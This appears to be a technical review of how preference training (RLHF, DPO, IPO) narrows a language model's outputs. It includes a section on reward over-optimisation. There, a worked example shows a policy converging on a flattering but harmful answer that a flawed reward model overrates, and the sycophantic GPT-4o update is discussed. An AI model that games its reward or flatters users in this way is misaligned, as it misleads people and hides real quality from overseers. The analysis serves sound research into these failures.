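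People would rarely all agree on which of two acceptable responses is better, but a small sample of them easily can. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that 80% of people prefer to another. Three independent judgements would all favour that response 51% of the time. A single judgement would favour the other response 20% of the time, and the optimum would then give no probability to the response that most people prefer.

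With more than two responses, finite scores exist only if the responses cannot be split into two groups where one group won every recorded comparison between them. A response that has lost all its comparisons, or won them all, forms such a group by itself. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect responses that have lost every comparison to be very common in real data. When there are many possible responses and few labels, some responses appear only once or twice and never win. The policy ought to stay close to the reference policy on these, since the data provide little evidence about them, but DPO pushes their probability towards zero.

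They tested the opposite case with three responses and one recorded judgement for each pair. The judgements formed a consistent order, so one response won both its comparisons. In all ten runs at each setting, DPO ended up producing only that response, whatever the value of τ. IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy when τ was large.

According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, standard RLHF is less exposed to this problem than DPO because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the reward gap from becoming infinite. The policy stays near the reference policy because the reward model doesn't fit the labels perfectly. DPO lacks this protection, though developers can still stop its training early.

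A finite gap can still be too large. Suppose regularisation holds the gap from a single judgement to 1.6, which predicts that 83% of people would agree with it. At τ = 0.1, the losing response's odds still fall by a factor of about 9 million. Neural networks also reduce the problem because they share weights between pairs. If raters disagree about many similar pairs, the network tends to average their judgements, even when each pair has only one judgement.

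### Raters who favour familiar text

More judgements of each pair would correct chance unanimity, but not a bias that most raters share. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verbalized Sampling* that such a bias explains mode collapse. They argue that raters reward a response partly for being conventional, because people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They cite psychological findings such as the mere-exposure effect, by which people come to like things they have met before.

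To model this, they use the log-probability of a response under a pretrained model as a measure of how typical it is:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y).

Here r_true is the response's real usefulness for the task and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/τ) · exp(r_true(y)/τ).

Any positive α raises the reference policy to a power above 1. Equally useful responses then no longer keep the reference policy's proportions, because the bias favours whichever was already most common.

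To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of responses from the HelpSteer dataset. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. The response with the higher likelihood under a base model also tended to have the higher score for overall helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

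Taken at face value, an α of 0.57 implies an exponent of 6.7 at τ = 0.1. For the four metaphors with equal true rewards, this exponent would raise the river's share from 40% to 87% and leave the thief with 13%, the weaver with 0.8% and the candle with less than 0.01%.

But these numbers probably overstate the effect on longer responses. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, while the estimate uses log-likelihood per token, so the two agree only for one-token responses and differ more as length grows. For example, one of two equally useful 100-token responses might have tokens that are on average 10% more probable. At τ = 0.1, a per-token bias, as in the estimate, multiplies that response's odds by 1.7. A bias on the whole response with the same α multiplies them by more than 10²³.

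Part of the estimated α may reflect real quality rather than bias. Two responses can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and clear writing may be more probable under a base model. The formula also assumes that raters' sense of what is typical matches the reference policy. The test used base models, but developers usually take a fine-tuned model as the reference.

The evidence that raters prefer conventional text is stronger than the evidence for how large that preference is. If this typicality bias is real, collecting more preference data will not remove it, because, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* observes, even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it. Zhang and colleagues give the bias a central role in mode collapse. The Olmo measurements cast doubt on that as a general explanation, because the models' outputs had lost most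 of their variety before any training on preference data.

### Whether a narrow optimum is a fault

A policy that always gives the best answer scores highest on the objective, and is often what a user wants. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that sharpening can help when disagreement between raters is random error. If each rater has a 60% chance of recognising the better response, a policy that produces it 60% of the time is reproducing the raters' mistakes. Raising the preference to a high power then works like a majority vote. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems, and softer versions did better only on hard problems with many attempts.

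Even when users disagree about which response is best, a policy that always gives the most popular one satisfies more of them than a policy that varies its responses, if each person sees only one response. Suppose 60% of users want only the first response and 40% want only the second. A policy that always gives the first satisfies 60% of users. A policy that gives the first 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time satisfies 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4, or 52%, on average.

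The matching policy does better when people can ask again. With two independent responses, it gives 76% of users at least one that they want, while the fixed policy still satisfies the same 60%. Slocum and colleagues make a similar point about problem-solving. If 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use one technique and 40% use another, a sharpened policy may use the first technique on every attempt at a problem that needs the second.

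The 40% who hold the minority view also never see it in the model's answers, however often they ask, and an average does not show this loss. Someone who takes those answers as a sample of opinion would conclude that everybody agrees. Sharpening can also distort a model's confidence about facts. Slocum and colleagues found that, on two multiple-choice benchmarks, DPO made the Mistral model's probabilities a worse guide to its accuracy than the base model's.

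The right policy therefore depends on why raters disagree, but τ is usually the same for every prompt, so it sharpens a division over values exactly as much as it sharpens noise. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, raters disagree about 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that researchers attribute much of this to noise. Anonymous comparisons cannot show whether disagreement comes from noise or values, but asking the same people twice can. If each answer independently has a 60% chance of picking the favourite, a rater's two answers will match 52% of the time. If 60% of raters firmly hold one view and 40% the other, each rater's two answers will always match.

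## What long training does against a fixed reward model

The optimum shows where training would end, but a developer can stop long before then. To follow the policy on its way, suppose the reward model stays fixed and training proceeds in small steps. At each step, the new policy maximises its expected reward minus a charge for moving away from the current policy, π_k:

Σ π(y) · r(y) − (1/η) · KL(π‖π_k).

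This is the usual penalised objective with π_k as the reference policy and 1/η as the KL weight, so it has the same kind of solution:

π_(k+1)(y) ∝ π_k(y) · exp(η · r(y)).

For small η, this is the natural-gradient update, which limits how much each step changes the policy's probabilities, whereas ordinary gradient methods limit how much each step changes the model's parameters.

### The time course

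Let t = ηk be the amount of training after k steps. Every step multiplies a response's probability by exp(η · r(y)) before rescaling, so a policy that starts from the reference policy reaches

π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(t · r(y)).

If one response leads another by Δr in reward, its log-odds over the other therefore grow by Δr · t, without limit.

Now add the KL penalty towards the reference policy. Write ℓ for how far the log-odds have moved from their value under the reference policy. Each step now changes ℓ by η · (Δr − τℓ), so the penalty slows the growth more and more as the policy moves away. For small steps, this gives

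ℓ(t) = (Δr/τ) · (1 − e^(−τt)),

which levels off at Δr/τ, the value at the optimum. The table shows how often the policy produces the favourite when raters prefer it 60% of the time (Δr = 0.405) and the reference policy is even.

| Training time t | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 50% | 88% | 98.3% | 99.97% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| τ = 0.1 | 50% | 83% | 93% | 97% | 98.2% | 98.3% |

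At t = 10, the policy trained without a penalty is exactly the optimum for a penalty weight of τ = 0.1. This equivalence holds for any number of responses, because exp(t · r(y)) equals exp(r(y)/τ) when τ = 1/t. Stopping early therefore acts like a penalty, and training twice as long is equivalent to halving τ. In the earlier example of metaphors for time, where the river scores 0.2 higher than the others, unpenalised training raises the river's share from 40% to 83% at t = 10, 97% at t = 20 and 99.99% at t = 50.

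A developer who uses a KL penalty and also stops early gets an effective KL weight of τ/(1 − e^(−τt)), or about 0.16 for τ = 0.1 and t = 10. In this idealised setting, the penalty changes how fast the policy moves and where it stops, but not which policies it passes through.

These formulas assume that training can adjust each response separately. A neural network shares parameters between responses, so stopping early is only approximately equivalent to adding a penalty.

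### How ordinary policy gradient breaks ties

The natural gradient preserves the ratio between two equally good responses, but the ordinary policy gradient doesn't. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Call a response's reward minus the policy's current average reward its advantage, a(y). The gradient of the expected reward then changes the score of y at the rate π(y) · a(y). The factor π(y) appears because the policy receives a reward for a response only when it produces that response. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives the consequence for any two responses:

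rate of change of log(π(y)/π(y′)) = π(y) · a(y) − π(y′) · a(y′).

For example, a policy might give probabilities of 60% and 20% to two equally good answers, each with a reward of 1, and 20% to a worthless answer with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.2. The first answer's score rises at a rate of 0.6 · 0.2 = 0.12 and the second's at 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.04, so the first becomes more likely relative to the second only because it was more likely at the start.

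The paper describes a feedback loop in which the more common answer gains faster, which makes it more common still. It concludes that the ratio between the two answers grows exponentially and that collapse is unavoidable. When the two have exactly equal rewards, however, the equation implies that the ratio grows more slowly. Both answers have an advantage only because a worthless third answer lowers the average reward, and that advantage shrinks as the worthless answer disappears. By the time the worthless answer is down to 1%, the good ones stand at about 90% and 9%, whereas the natural gradient would have left them at 74% and 25%. They reach 97% and 3% when it is down to 0.1%, which takes about nine times as long as reaching 1%. The less common answer keeps losing share, but more and more slowly. The paper's abstract also says that the log-odds change linearly with the difference in reward,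 which is true of the natural gradient but not of the equation the paper proves.

Training can also favour a slightly worse answer at first if that answer is more common. If a common answer has a probability of 60% and a reward of 0.9, a rare one has a probability of 5% and a reward of 1, and all others have a reward of 0, the common answer's score rises about nine times as fast as the rare one's. Exact training would eventually favour the better answer, but a developer might stop before then.

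The theorem covers expected reward without a KL penalty. With the penalty, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's proportions between answers with equal reward, so training that reached that optimum would undo the tie-breaking.

In one of the paper's experiments, a learner moves across a grid to either of two destinations with the same reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The researchers trained it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response's reward with the average for a group of samples. The learner found both destinations early but ended up going to the one with 35 paths almost every time, despite an entropy bonus.

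The researchers also trained Gemma 3 4B on three puzzles whose complete sets of valid answers are known. Samples from the model trained with GRPO covered 16%, 32% and 9.5% of the valid answers. When the researchers divided each reward by the answer's frequency in its group, coverage rose to 44%, 90% and 61%. This supports the idea that weighting by frequency causes some of the narrowing. But the paper gives no coverage figures for the model before training, so the results don't show how much variety GRPO removed.

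### Rare modes that sampling misses

The equations so far use exact averages, but real training estimates them from samples. Rare modes can therefore vanish by chance, as they do when a model trains on generated text. If a good mode has a probability of 1%, sixteen sampled responses to a prompt have an 85% chance of missing it. Updates that make the sampled good responses more likely then make the missed mode less likely. When the mode is sampled, its probability rises a lot at once, which can offset these losses on average. But after many misses in a row, the mode may become so rare that it is almost never sampled again.

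*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) isolates this effect by giving every response a reward of 1. The reward then favours no response, and the updates cancel out on average, but each update still makes the sampled responses more likely. Suppose a policy split evenly between two responses moves to 60–40, with equal probability in either direction. The average probability of each response is still 50%, but the policy's entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 either way.

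Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls whenever entropy is a concave function of the parameters along the possible updates. A single step can still raise entropy, as when a policy that splits 60–40 between two responses moves to 50–50. But if the policy is equally likely to move to 70–30, its average entropy falls from 0.673 to 0.652 nats. The result also holds if every response gets a reward of −1, even though training then penalises the most common responses most often.

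A policy can keep losing diversity after it has learned to solve all its training examples. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a network of 100 points, with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. Without a KL penalty, the model's training accuracy reached 100% and stayed there. But the number of different correct paths in 100 samples kept falling until the model produced only one path for each pair of endpoints, and accuracy on new pairs eventually fell too. With a penalty, the model kept more paths but could not reach full training accuracy.

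Sampling noise can explain the loss of diversity at 100% accuracy. Tie-breaking by the average gradient can't, because every response then has the same reward and that gradient is zero. Wang and colleagues measure the KL divergence from an even distribution over the valid next steps to the policy's distribution. This divergence is a convex function of the scores, so random changes to them that average to zero can only raise its expected value.

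Subtracting the average reward, as GRPO does, removes this source of drift when all responses in a group have the same reward, because the update is then exactly zero. It can't remove the noise in groups that mix good and bad responses. In an ablation by Huang and colleagues, methods that subtract such an average consistently reduced the loss of entropy.

### When the favoured mode is a bad one

The policy concentrates on whatever the reward model scores highest, including responses whose scores are too high. These errors can come from missing or scarce comparisons, or from a reward model that is too simple. They may hardly matter early in training, because the reference policy rarely produces those responses.

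Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a good one 9.9% of the time and a flattering but harmful one 0.1% of the time. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −2. The reward model is right about the first two but scores the flattering answer at 2. Without a penalty, the natural gradient gives:

| Training time t | Ordinary | Good | Flattering | Learned reward | True reward |
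|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2.5 | 40% | 53% | 7% | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 1.22 | −0.06 |
| 6 | 0.4% | 20% | 80% | 1.79 | −1.40 |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 2.00 | −1.99 |

This is reward over-optimisation. The learned reward rises throughout, while the true reward peaks at about t = 2.5 and then falls. The policy ends up concentrated on a single bad mode. Entropy over the three kinds of answer first rises from 0.33 to 0.88 at t = 2.5, because the good answer becomes more common, and later falls to 0.03. A developer who monitored only the learned reward would see nothing wrong, and one who also monitored entropy would see an improvement at first.

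A KL weight of 0.4 would hold the policy near its best point here, but a weight of 0.1 would let it reach the state in the last row. The right weight depends on the size of the errors, which the developer can't determine from the learned reward.

Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy earns high scores from the reward model even on new prompts, but the scores no longer reflect what people want. He describes early chat models that repeated stock phrases or hedged without answering, and shows one output that just repeats the word "JavaScript".

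His main recent case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later because the model agreed with almost anything users told it. Part of the reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the other signals. Offline tests looked good and users in trials preferred the new version, although expert testers felt that something was off. The case shows how a popular trait can dominate training, but the published account has no curve of quality against training time.

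### The scaling law for over-optimisation

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton produced such curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). People could not judge every version of a policy during training, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They fitted smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

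They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the change in gold reward:

best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d).

Here α measures how much early optimisation helps, and β (unrelated to any KL weight) measures how quickly over-optimisation undoes the gain. Both change smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, so the researchers could predict the gold reward for other sizes. With larger proxies, the gold reward peaks later and falls more gently. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that more comparison data also helps.

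The time course above suggests why d is a natural scale, at least early in training. Let V be the variance of the learned reward among the reference policy's responses. For small t, the expected learned reward rises by about V · t and the KL divergence is about V · t²/2. The gain is therefore about √(2V · KL), so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n for a similar gain, so KL divergence alone is not enough to compare how far two methods have optimised. Larger policies started out better and gained less, but their gold reward peaked at about the same KL divergence as that of smaller policies.

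Gao and colleagues also found that, at a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The idealised time course helps explain why the gold score did not improve. If the penalty only makes the policy go through the same changes more slowly and stop sooner, stopping an unpenalised run at the same point would produce the same policy. This does not explain the higher proxy score, since identical policies would also have the same proxy score.

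*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same rise and fall as consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that it also appears in methods without a separate reward model. The latter paper criticises earlier studies for taking the proxy as given without examining how far a policy can safely move with a particular amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues had varied the amount of data but found no explicit law for its effect.

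In Anthropic's version of the experiment, which Lambert also describes, researchers split a set of human preferences in half, fitted a 52-billion-parameter preference model to each half, and trained the policy against only one of them. Disagreement between the two models can reveal over-optimisation, but not errors that both learned from the same raters. Similarly, a gold model can substitute for people only to the extent that its judgements match theirs.

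### Entropy through training

These curves show the quality of responses but not their variety. In experiments that measure entropy during training, entropy does not reliably indicate either.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. They kept the part of the penalty that rewards variety and dropped the other part, which favours responses likely under the reference policy. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and divided the bonus by response length so that the models could not increase it by writing longer summaries.

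At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, every model trained with the bonus over-optimised, whatever the bonus's weight, while training with a KL penalty was stable. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised with all six weights the researchers tried, and did so again at half that learning rate.

The entropy bonus fell during the stable runs and rose during the over-optimised ones, so a rise in entropy can accompany a decline in quality. Removing the bonus from the smallest model's stable runs gave similar results, so the bonus was not keeping them stable.

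A likely reason is that an entropy bonus amounts to a KL penalty towards a uniform policy, which would produce almost only gibberish. As the policy drifts away from ordinary text, a KL penalty towards a real language model grows and pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus increases because the responses become less probable.

When the researchers penalised entropy instead of rewarding it, the 1-billion-parameter model no longer over-optimised at the higher learning rate. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still did, except where the penalty was so weak that learning stalled. They ran each configuration only once, so the odd behaviour of the middle-sized model may be partly chance.

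A KL penalty also has to work as intended. Developers can only estimate the divergence from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, study two common estimates. With ρ for the ratio π_ref/π at a sampled token, they are

K1 = −log ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

Both estimates have the right average, but training depends on their gradients, which depend on where the developer puts the estimate. The developer can subtract it from the reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly. The second option leaves out the effect that changing the policy has on which responses it produces.

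With K1 in the loss, the average gradient of the penalty is exactly zero. The gradient of −log ρ is the gradient of log π, and its average over the policy's own responses is the gradient of their total probability, which is zero because that total is always 1. The penalty therefore does not restrain the policy on average, even though the code contains a KL weight. Such a run would follow the upper row of the time-course table, with some extra noise.

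Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems with an automatic check of the answers.

| Estimate and position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Wrong, but similar to a forward KL penalty on each token | Stable |

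Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward did better. At a KL weight of 0.05, its accuracy for Qwen was 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. "Collapse" in this study means a fall in accuracy. The researchers did not measure how many kinds of correct solution the models kept, so the results show when a penalty fails but not how many modes the model then loses.

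Reinforcement learning with automatic checks also provides the best-known relation between entropy and performance. According to Huang and colleagues, Cui and colleagues reported in 2025 that entropy falls roughly in a straight line as accuracy rises. It would be easy to read this as a price in variety that a model pays for each gain in accuracy. But much of the relation could arise without any loss of variety among correct answers. If ρ now stands for accuracy, and H₊ and H₋ for the entropies of the correct and incorrect responses, the total entropy is

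H = h(ρ) + ρ · H₊ + (1 − ρ) · H₋,

where h(ρ), the entropy of whether a response is correct, is at most log 2. For long responses the other two terms are much larger, so if H₊ and H₋ stay fixed, the total changes almost linearly with accuracy.

Huang and colleagues found that incorrect responses typically have several times the entropy of correct ones. Suppose the entropy is 50 for correct responses (H₊) and 150 for incorrect ones (H₋). Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% then cuts total entropy from 130.5 to 70.5, even though the correct responses are as varied as before.

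This can't be the whole explanation, because the entropy of correct responses also falls in practice. When Huang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics for 20 passes without a KL penalty, the model improved on problems like those in its training set, but its pass@k fell sharply on a much harder set.

The relation also concerns rewards from an automatic check, which gives all correct answers the same reward and is rarely wrong about them. A reward model fitted to comparisons gives acceptable responses different scores and can rank a bad one highest. In RLHF, falling entropy may therefore mean that the policy is producing fewer bad responses, losing good ones or converging on responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

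## Repeated rounds in which the policy supplies its own comparisons

In the setup so far, the developer collects comparisons once and then trains. Many developers instead show raters responses from the new policy, fit the new judgements and train again, sometimes for several rounds. Each policy then determines μ, which helps to determine the next policy.

### When better responses enter the comparisons

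After one round of preference training, a policy writes fewer bad responses, so raters see fewer of them in the next round. The effect is easiest to follow with IPO, in an example with three responses (best, middle and worst). Preferences between them follow a Bradley–Terry model with rewards of 1, 0 and −4, the reference policy gives each response the same probability, and τ = 0.1.

| Best, middle and worst in μ | Best's lead over middle in win rate | Odds of best over middle | Best's share of the trained policy |
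|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5%, 90% | 0.033 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.158 | 4.8 | 83% |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.209 | 8.1 | 89% |

The best response beats the worst 99.3% of the time and the middle one beats it 98.2% of the time, so comparisons with the worst response hardly separate the other two. As the worst response disappears from μ, the odds of the best response over the middle one approach 10 to 1.

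Chen and colleagues prove a general version for strongly transitive tables. The responses are ranked from best to worst, and μ changes so that no response gains more share than any response ranked above it. When response i ranks above response j, i's advantage over j against an opponent k is p(i ≻ k) − p(j ≻ k). If, for every m, the average advantage against the top m opponents is at least the average against all opponents, then the change in μ can't reduce i's lead over j in the policy and normally increases it.

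When a pair does not meet the condition, the odds of the better response over the worse one can fall. The best response's advantages over the middle one are 0.23, 0.23 and 0.01, which meet the condition. The middle response's advantages over the worst are 0.26, 0.48 and 0.48, which fail it, and the odds of middle over worst fall from about 60 to 46 between the last two rows of the table.

Chen and colleagues argue that the condition is realistic for language, where a few good responses compete with each other and many bad ones lose to all of them. Under Bradley–Terry, suppose H of the K responses have rewards of at least 0 and the rest have rewards of at most −δ, with δ above about 2.1. Any two good responses then satisfy the condition if their rewards differ by at least 8 · (H/K + e^(−δ)). With 10 good responses among 1,000 and δ = 6, a difference of 0.1 is enough.

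Under all three choices of μ, DPO favours the best response over the middle one by about 22,000 to 1, because these preferences fit Bradley–Terry exactly. When preferences don't fit, μ can also change how concentrated DPO's policy is. Chen and colleagues show that a small shift of μ towards an even distribution, or towards the lowest-scoring response, reduces a weighted average of DPO's reward gaps. This result is weaker than the one for IPO and can only apply when preferences don't fit Bradley–Terry.

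### A model of repeated rounds

Chen and colleagues model repeated training with two settings that a developer controls. The on-policy fraction, λ, is the share of compared responses that come from the current policy, π_t. The rest come from a fixed source, π_0, such as an older model. The reference refresh, α, is how far the reference policy moves towards the current policy between rounds. Each round of IPO then has three steps:

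1. Set the round's reference policy: ref_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α).
2. Set the comparison distribution: μ_t = λ · π_t + (1 − λ) · π_0.
3. Train: π_(t+1)(y) ∝ ref_t(y) · exp(win rate of y against μ_t / τ).

Both settings correspond to existing methods. IPO-MD mixes the current policy's responses with others, and Trust-Region DPO updates the reference policy during training.

Suppose raters prefer the first of two responses 60% of the time, τ is 0.1, and the starting policy gives both equally often. The first response leads by 0.1 in win rate, so each round adds 0.1/τ = 1 to its log-odds. If α = 1, the log-odds grow without limit, and the policy gives the first response 73% of the time after one round, 88% after two and 99.3% after five. If α is below 1, each round keeps only a fraction α of the earlier log-odds before adding 1, so the log-odds settle at 1/(1 − α).

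| Reference refresh α | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final log-odds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | no limit |
| Final share of the preferred response | 73% | 88% | 99.3% | over 99.99% | 100% |

λ makes no difference here. The preferred response does 0.1 better than its rival against either opponent, so its lead is the same for every μ. The whole concentration comes from applying the same 60% preference again and again to a reference policy that already reflects it.

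For any number of responses, setting π_(t+1) equal to π_t shows where the rounds end if they settle:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(win rate of y against μ / (τ · (1 − α))),

where μ is the final comparison distribution. Refreshing the reference policy therefore amounts to lowering the KL weight from τ to τ · (1 − α). A developer who uses a τ of 0.1 and an α of 0.9 for many rounds is in effect training with a τ of 0.01. If λ = 1, the formula is also the penalised Nash equilibrium described earlier, with this lower KL weight.

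### Collapse under consistent preferences

Chen and colleagues' collapse theorem assumes a strongly transitive table in which each response does strictly better than the next one down against at least one opponent. The fixed source and the original reference policy must give every response some probability, and λ must be below 1. If α = 1, the policy converges to always giving the best response, and its entropy eventually falls in every round. If α is below 1, the theorem states that the best response's probability eventually reaches at least

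1 − 1/(e^c − 1), where c = λ(1 − λ) · g / (2τ(1 − α)).

Here g is the smallest gap in win rate between neighbours in the ranking, measured against π_0.

This bound needs a further condition on the reference policy. In the two-response example with α = 0.9, λ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the bound implies a share of about 60% for the preferred response, even if the original reference policy gives that response only once in a million times. In that case the log-odds start at −13.8 and the rounds add 10, so the policy actually settles at about 2%. One step of the proof includes the reference policy's log-odds, but the final bound omits them. The omission is harmless if the reference policy never favours a response over a better one. The paper's corresponding theorem for DPO keeps the log-odds term.

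For the same reason, the claim that later rounds dilute a diverse reference policy's influence, so that it can't fundamentally prevent concentration, is too strong when α is below 1. π_ref keeps its full weight in the formula for the final policy, though it can have little effect if τ · (1 − α) is small.

The theorem also doesn't show that on-policy comparisons cause collapse. Its bound contains the factor λ(1 − λ), so it is vacuous when λ is 0 or 1, yet the policy in the two-response example concentrates equally at both values. More on-policy comparisons can also spread a policy out. Suppose raters prefer response 1 to response 2 in 60% of comparisons, response 2 to response 3 in 60%, and response 1 to response 3 in 95%. With α = 0, τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the policy gives response 1 a probability of 84% if the comparisons come from a uniform source and 73% if they all come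 from the current policy. The probability is lower in the second case because response 1 outperforms response 2 by the most when both are compared with response 3, which the policy rarely produces.

The A/B/C example clearly shows how the two settings differ. It isn't strongly transitive, so the theorem doesn't cover it. These are the policies after ten rounds of IPO with τ = 0.1, starting from an even policy.

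| | All comparisons from an even source (λ = 0) | All comparisons from the current policy (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference fixed (α = 0)** | A 37%, B 60%, C 3% | A 64%, B 31%, C 6% |
| **Reference replaced (α = 1)** | A 1%, B 99% | A over 99.9% |

Here λ determines which answer is most probable, for the same reason that A overtook B under Nash-MD, and α determines whether the other answers keep any probability. If the comparisons become on-policy while the reference stays fixed, the majority's favourite becomes the most probable answer and B keeps nearly a third of the probability.

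### Cycles and convergence

If majorities prefer three responses in a cycle, the policy may never settle. Let each response beat the next with probability 1/2 + a, and let the reference policy and the fixed source both be even. An even policy then reproduces itself in every round. Chen and colleagues prove that this balance is unstable if

α² + a²λ²/(3τ²) > 1.

A policy that starts slightly off balance then moves further from balance and keeps cycling through the three responses. With 60% preferences, τ = 0.1 and λ = 1, this happens when α exceeds about 0.82. At α = 0.9, a small imbalance grows by about 7% per round, and each response becomes the favourite in turn, with a full cycle taking about 11 rounds. The response that the released model favours therefore depends on when the developer stops training. If α = 1, any on-policy comparisons make the balance unstable.

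DPO is more prone to this. When win rates are near 50%, its reward gaps are four times the differences in win rate, so the a² in the condition becomes 16a². With the same 60% preferences, τ and λ, the balance is unstable for every α.

Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence to a single policy from any start, for any preference table:

α + λN/(2τ) < 1.

N is the largest factor by which the table, with one half subtracted from every entry, can stretch a vector. For the three-response cycle with 60% preferences, N is 0.17, so at τ = 0.1 the condition is roughly α + 0.87λ < 1. If we know only that the table has K responses, N could be as large as (K − 1)/2. With 1,000 responses, τ = 0.1 and a fixed reference, the guarantee then holds only if fewer than one in 2,500 compared responses comes from the current policy. The condition for DPO is stricter. With three responses,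 an even source and half the compared responses on-policy, it requires a τ above 72, whereas developers use values below 1.

These conditions guarantee convergence, but policies often converge without meeting them. The two-response example with α = 0.9 and λ = 1 fails the IPO condition but still converges. With λ = 0, it meets the condition and converges to the same policy, which gives one response more than 99.99% of the time. A developer who tunes α and λ for stability can therefore still end up with a collapsed policy.

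### Simulated rounds on HelpSteer tables

To see how common these behaviours are, Chen and colleagues ran the IPO formula for 3,000 rounds on each of the 4,924 strongly transitive and 118 cyclic HelpSteer tables described earlier. Every run started from an even policy and used an even reference and source.

In the strongly transitive tables, raising either α or the ratio λ/τ drove the final policy's entropy sharply towards zero. In the cyclic tables, raising either increased the average size of the swings, although individual tables varied widely. Collapse at high values of α or λ/τ was therefore not confined to a few unusual tables.

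However, the researchers kept λ at 0.5 throughout and varied the ratio by changing τ. The runs show that a lower KL weight and a faster-moving reference concentrate the policy, but they don't test the effect of the on-policy fraction. The researchers also iterated a formula with known preference probabilities, and did not train a language model or collect new judgements in any round. A real pipeline has sampling error, shares parameters between responses and rarely runs for more than a few rounds.

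### Fresh comparisons against over-optimisation

The formula assumes that every round reads the preference table without error, so a new round has no mistakes to correct. In practice, correcting mistakes is the main reason for collecting new comparisons.

The reward model scored the flattering answer at 2, although its true reward was −2. The initial policy gives this answer 0.1% of the time, so only about two in 1,000 pairs of responses compare it with another answer. By t = 4, the policy gives it 32% of the time, and about 435 pairs in 1,000 would include that comparison. Raters would reject the flattering answer in nearly all of them, and a new reward model would learn the correct score. If the developer waits until t = 10, the policy gives the flattering answer 99.6% of the time and only about eight pairs in 1,000 compare it with anything else, so the collapsed policy produces few of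 the comparisons that could correct it.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds using a "gold" reward model in place of human raters, as Gao and colleagues had. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the reward models used to train the policy had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the researchers labelled pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, fitted a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a KL weight of only 0.0001.

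Over-optimisation decreased each round, though most of the improvement came in the first three rounds and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. When the researchers restarted the policy from the initial model each round, fourth-round scores stayed positive at KL divergences that high, however they combined the data.

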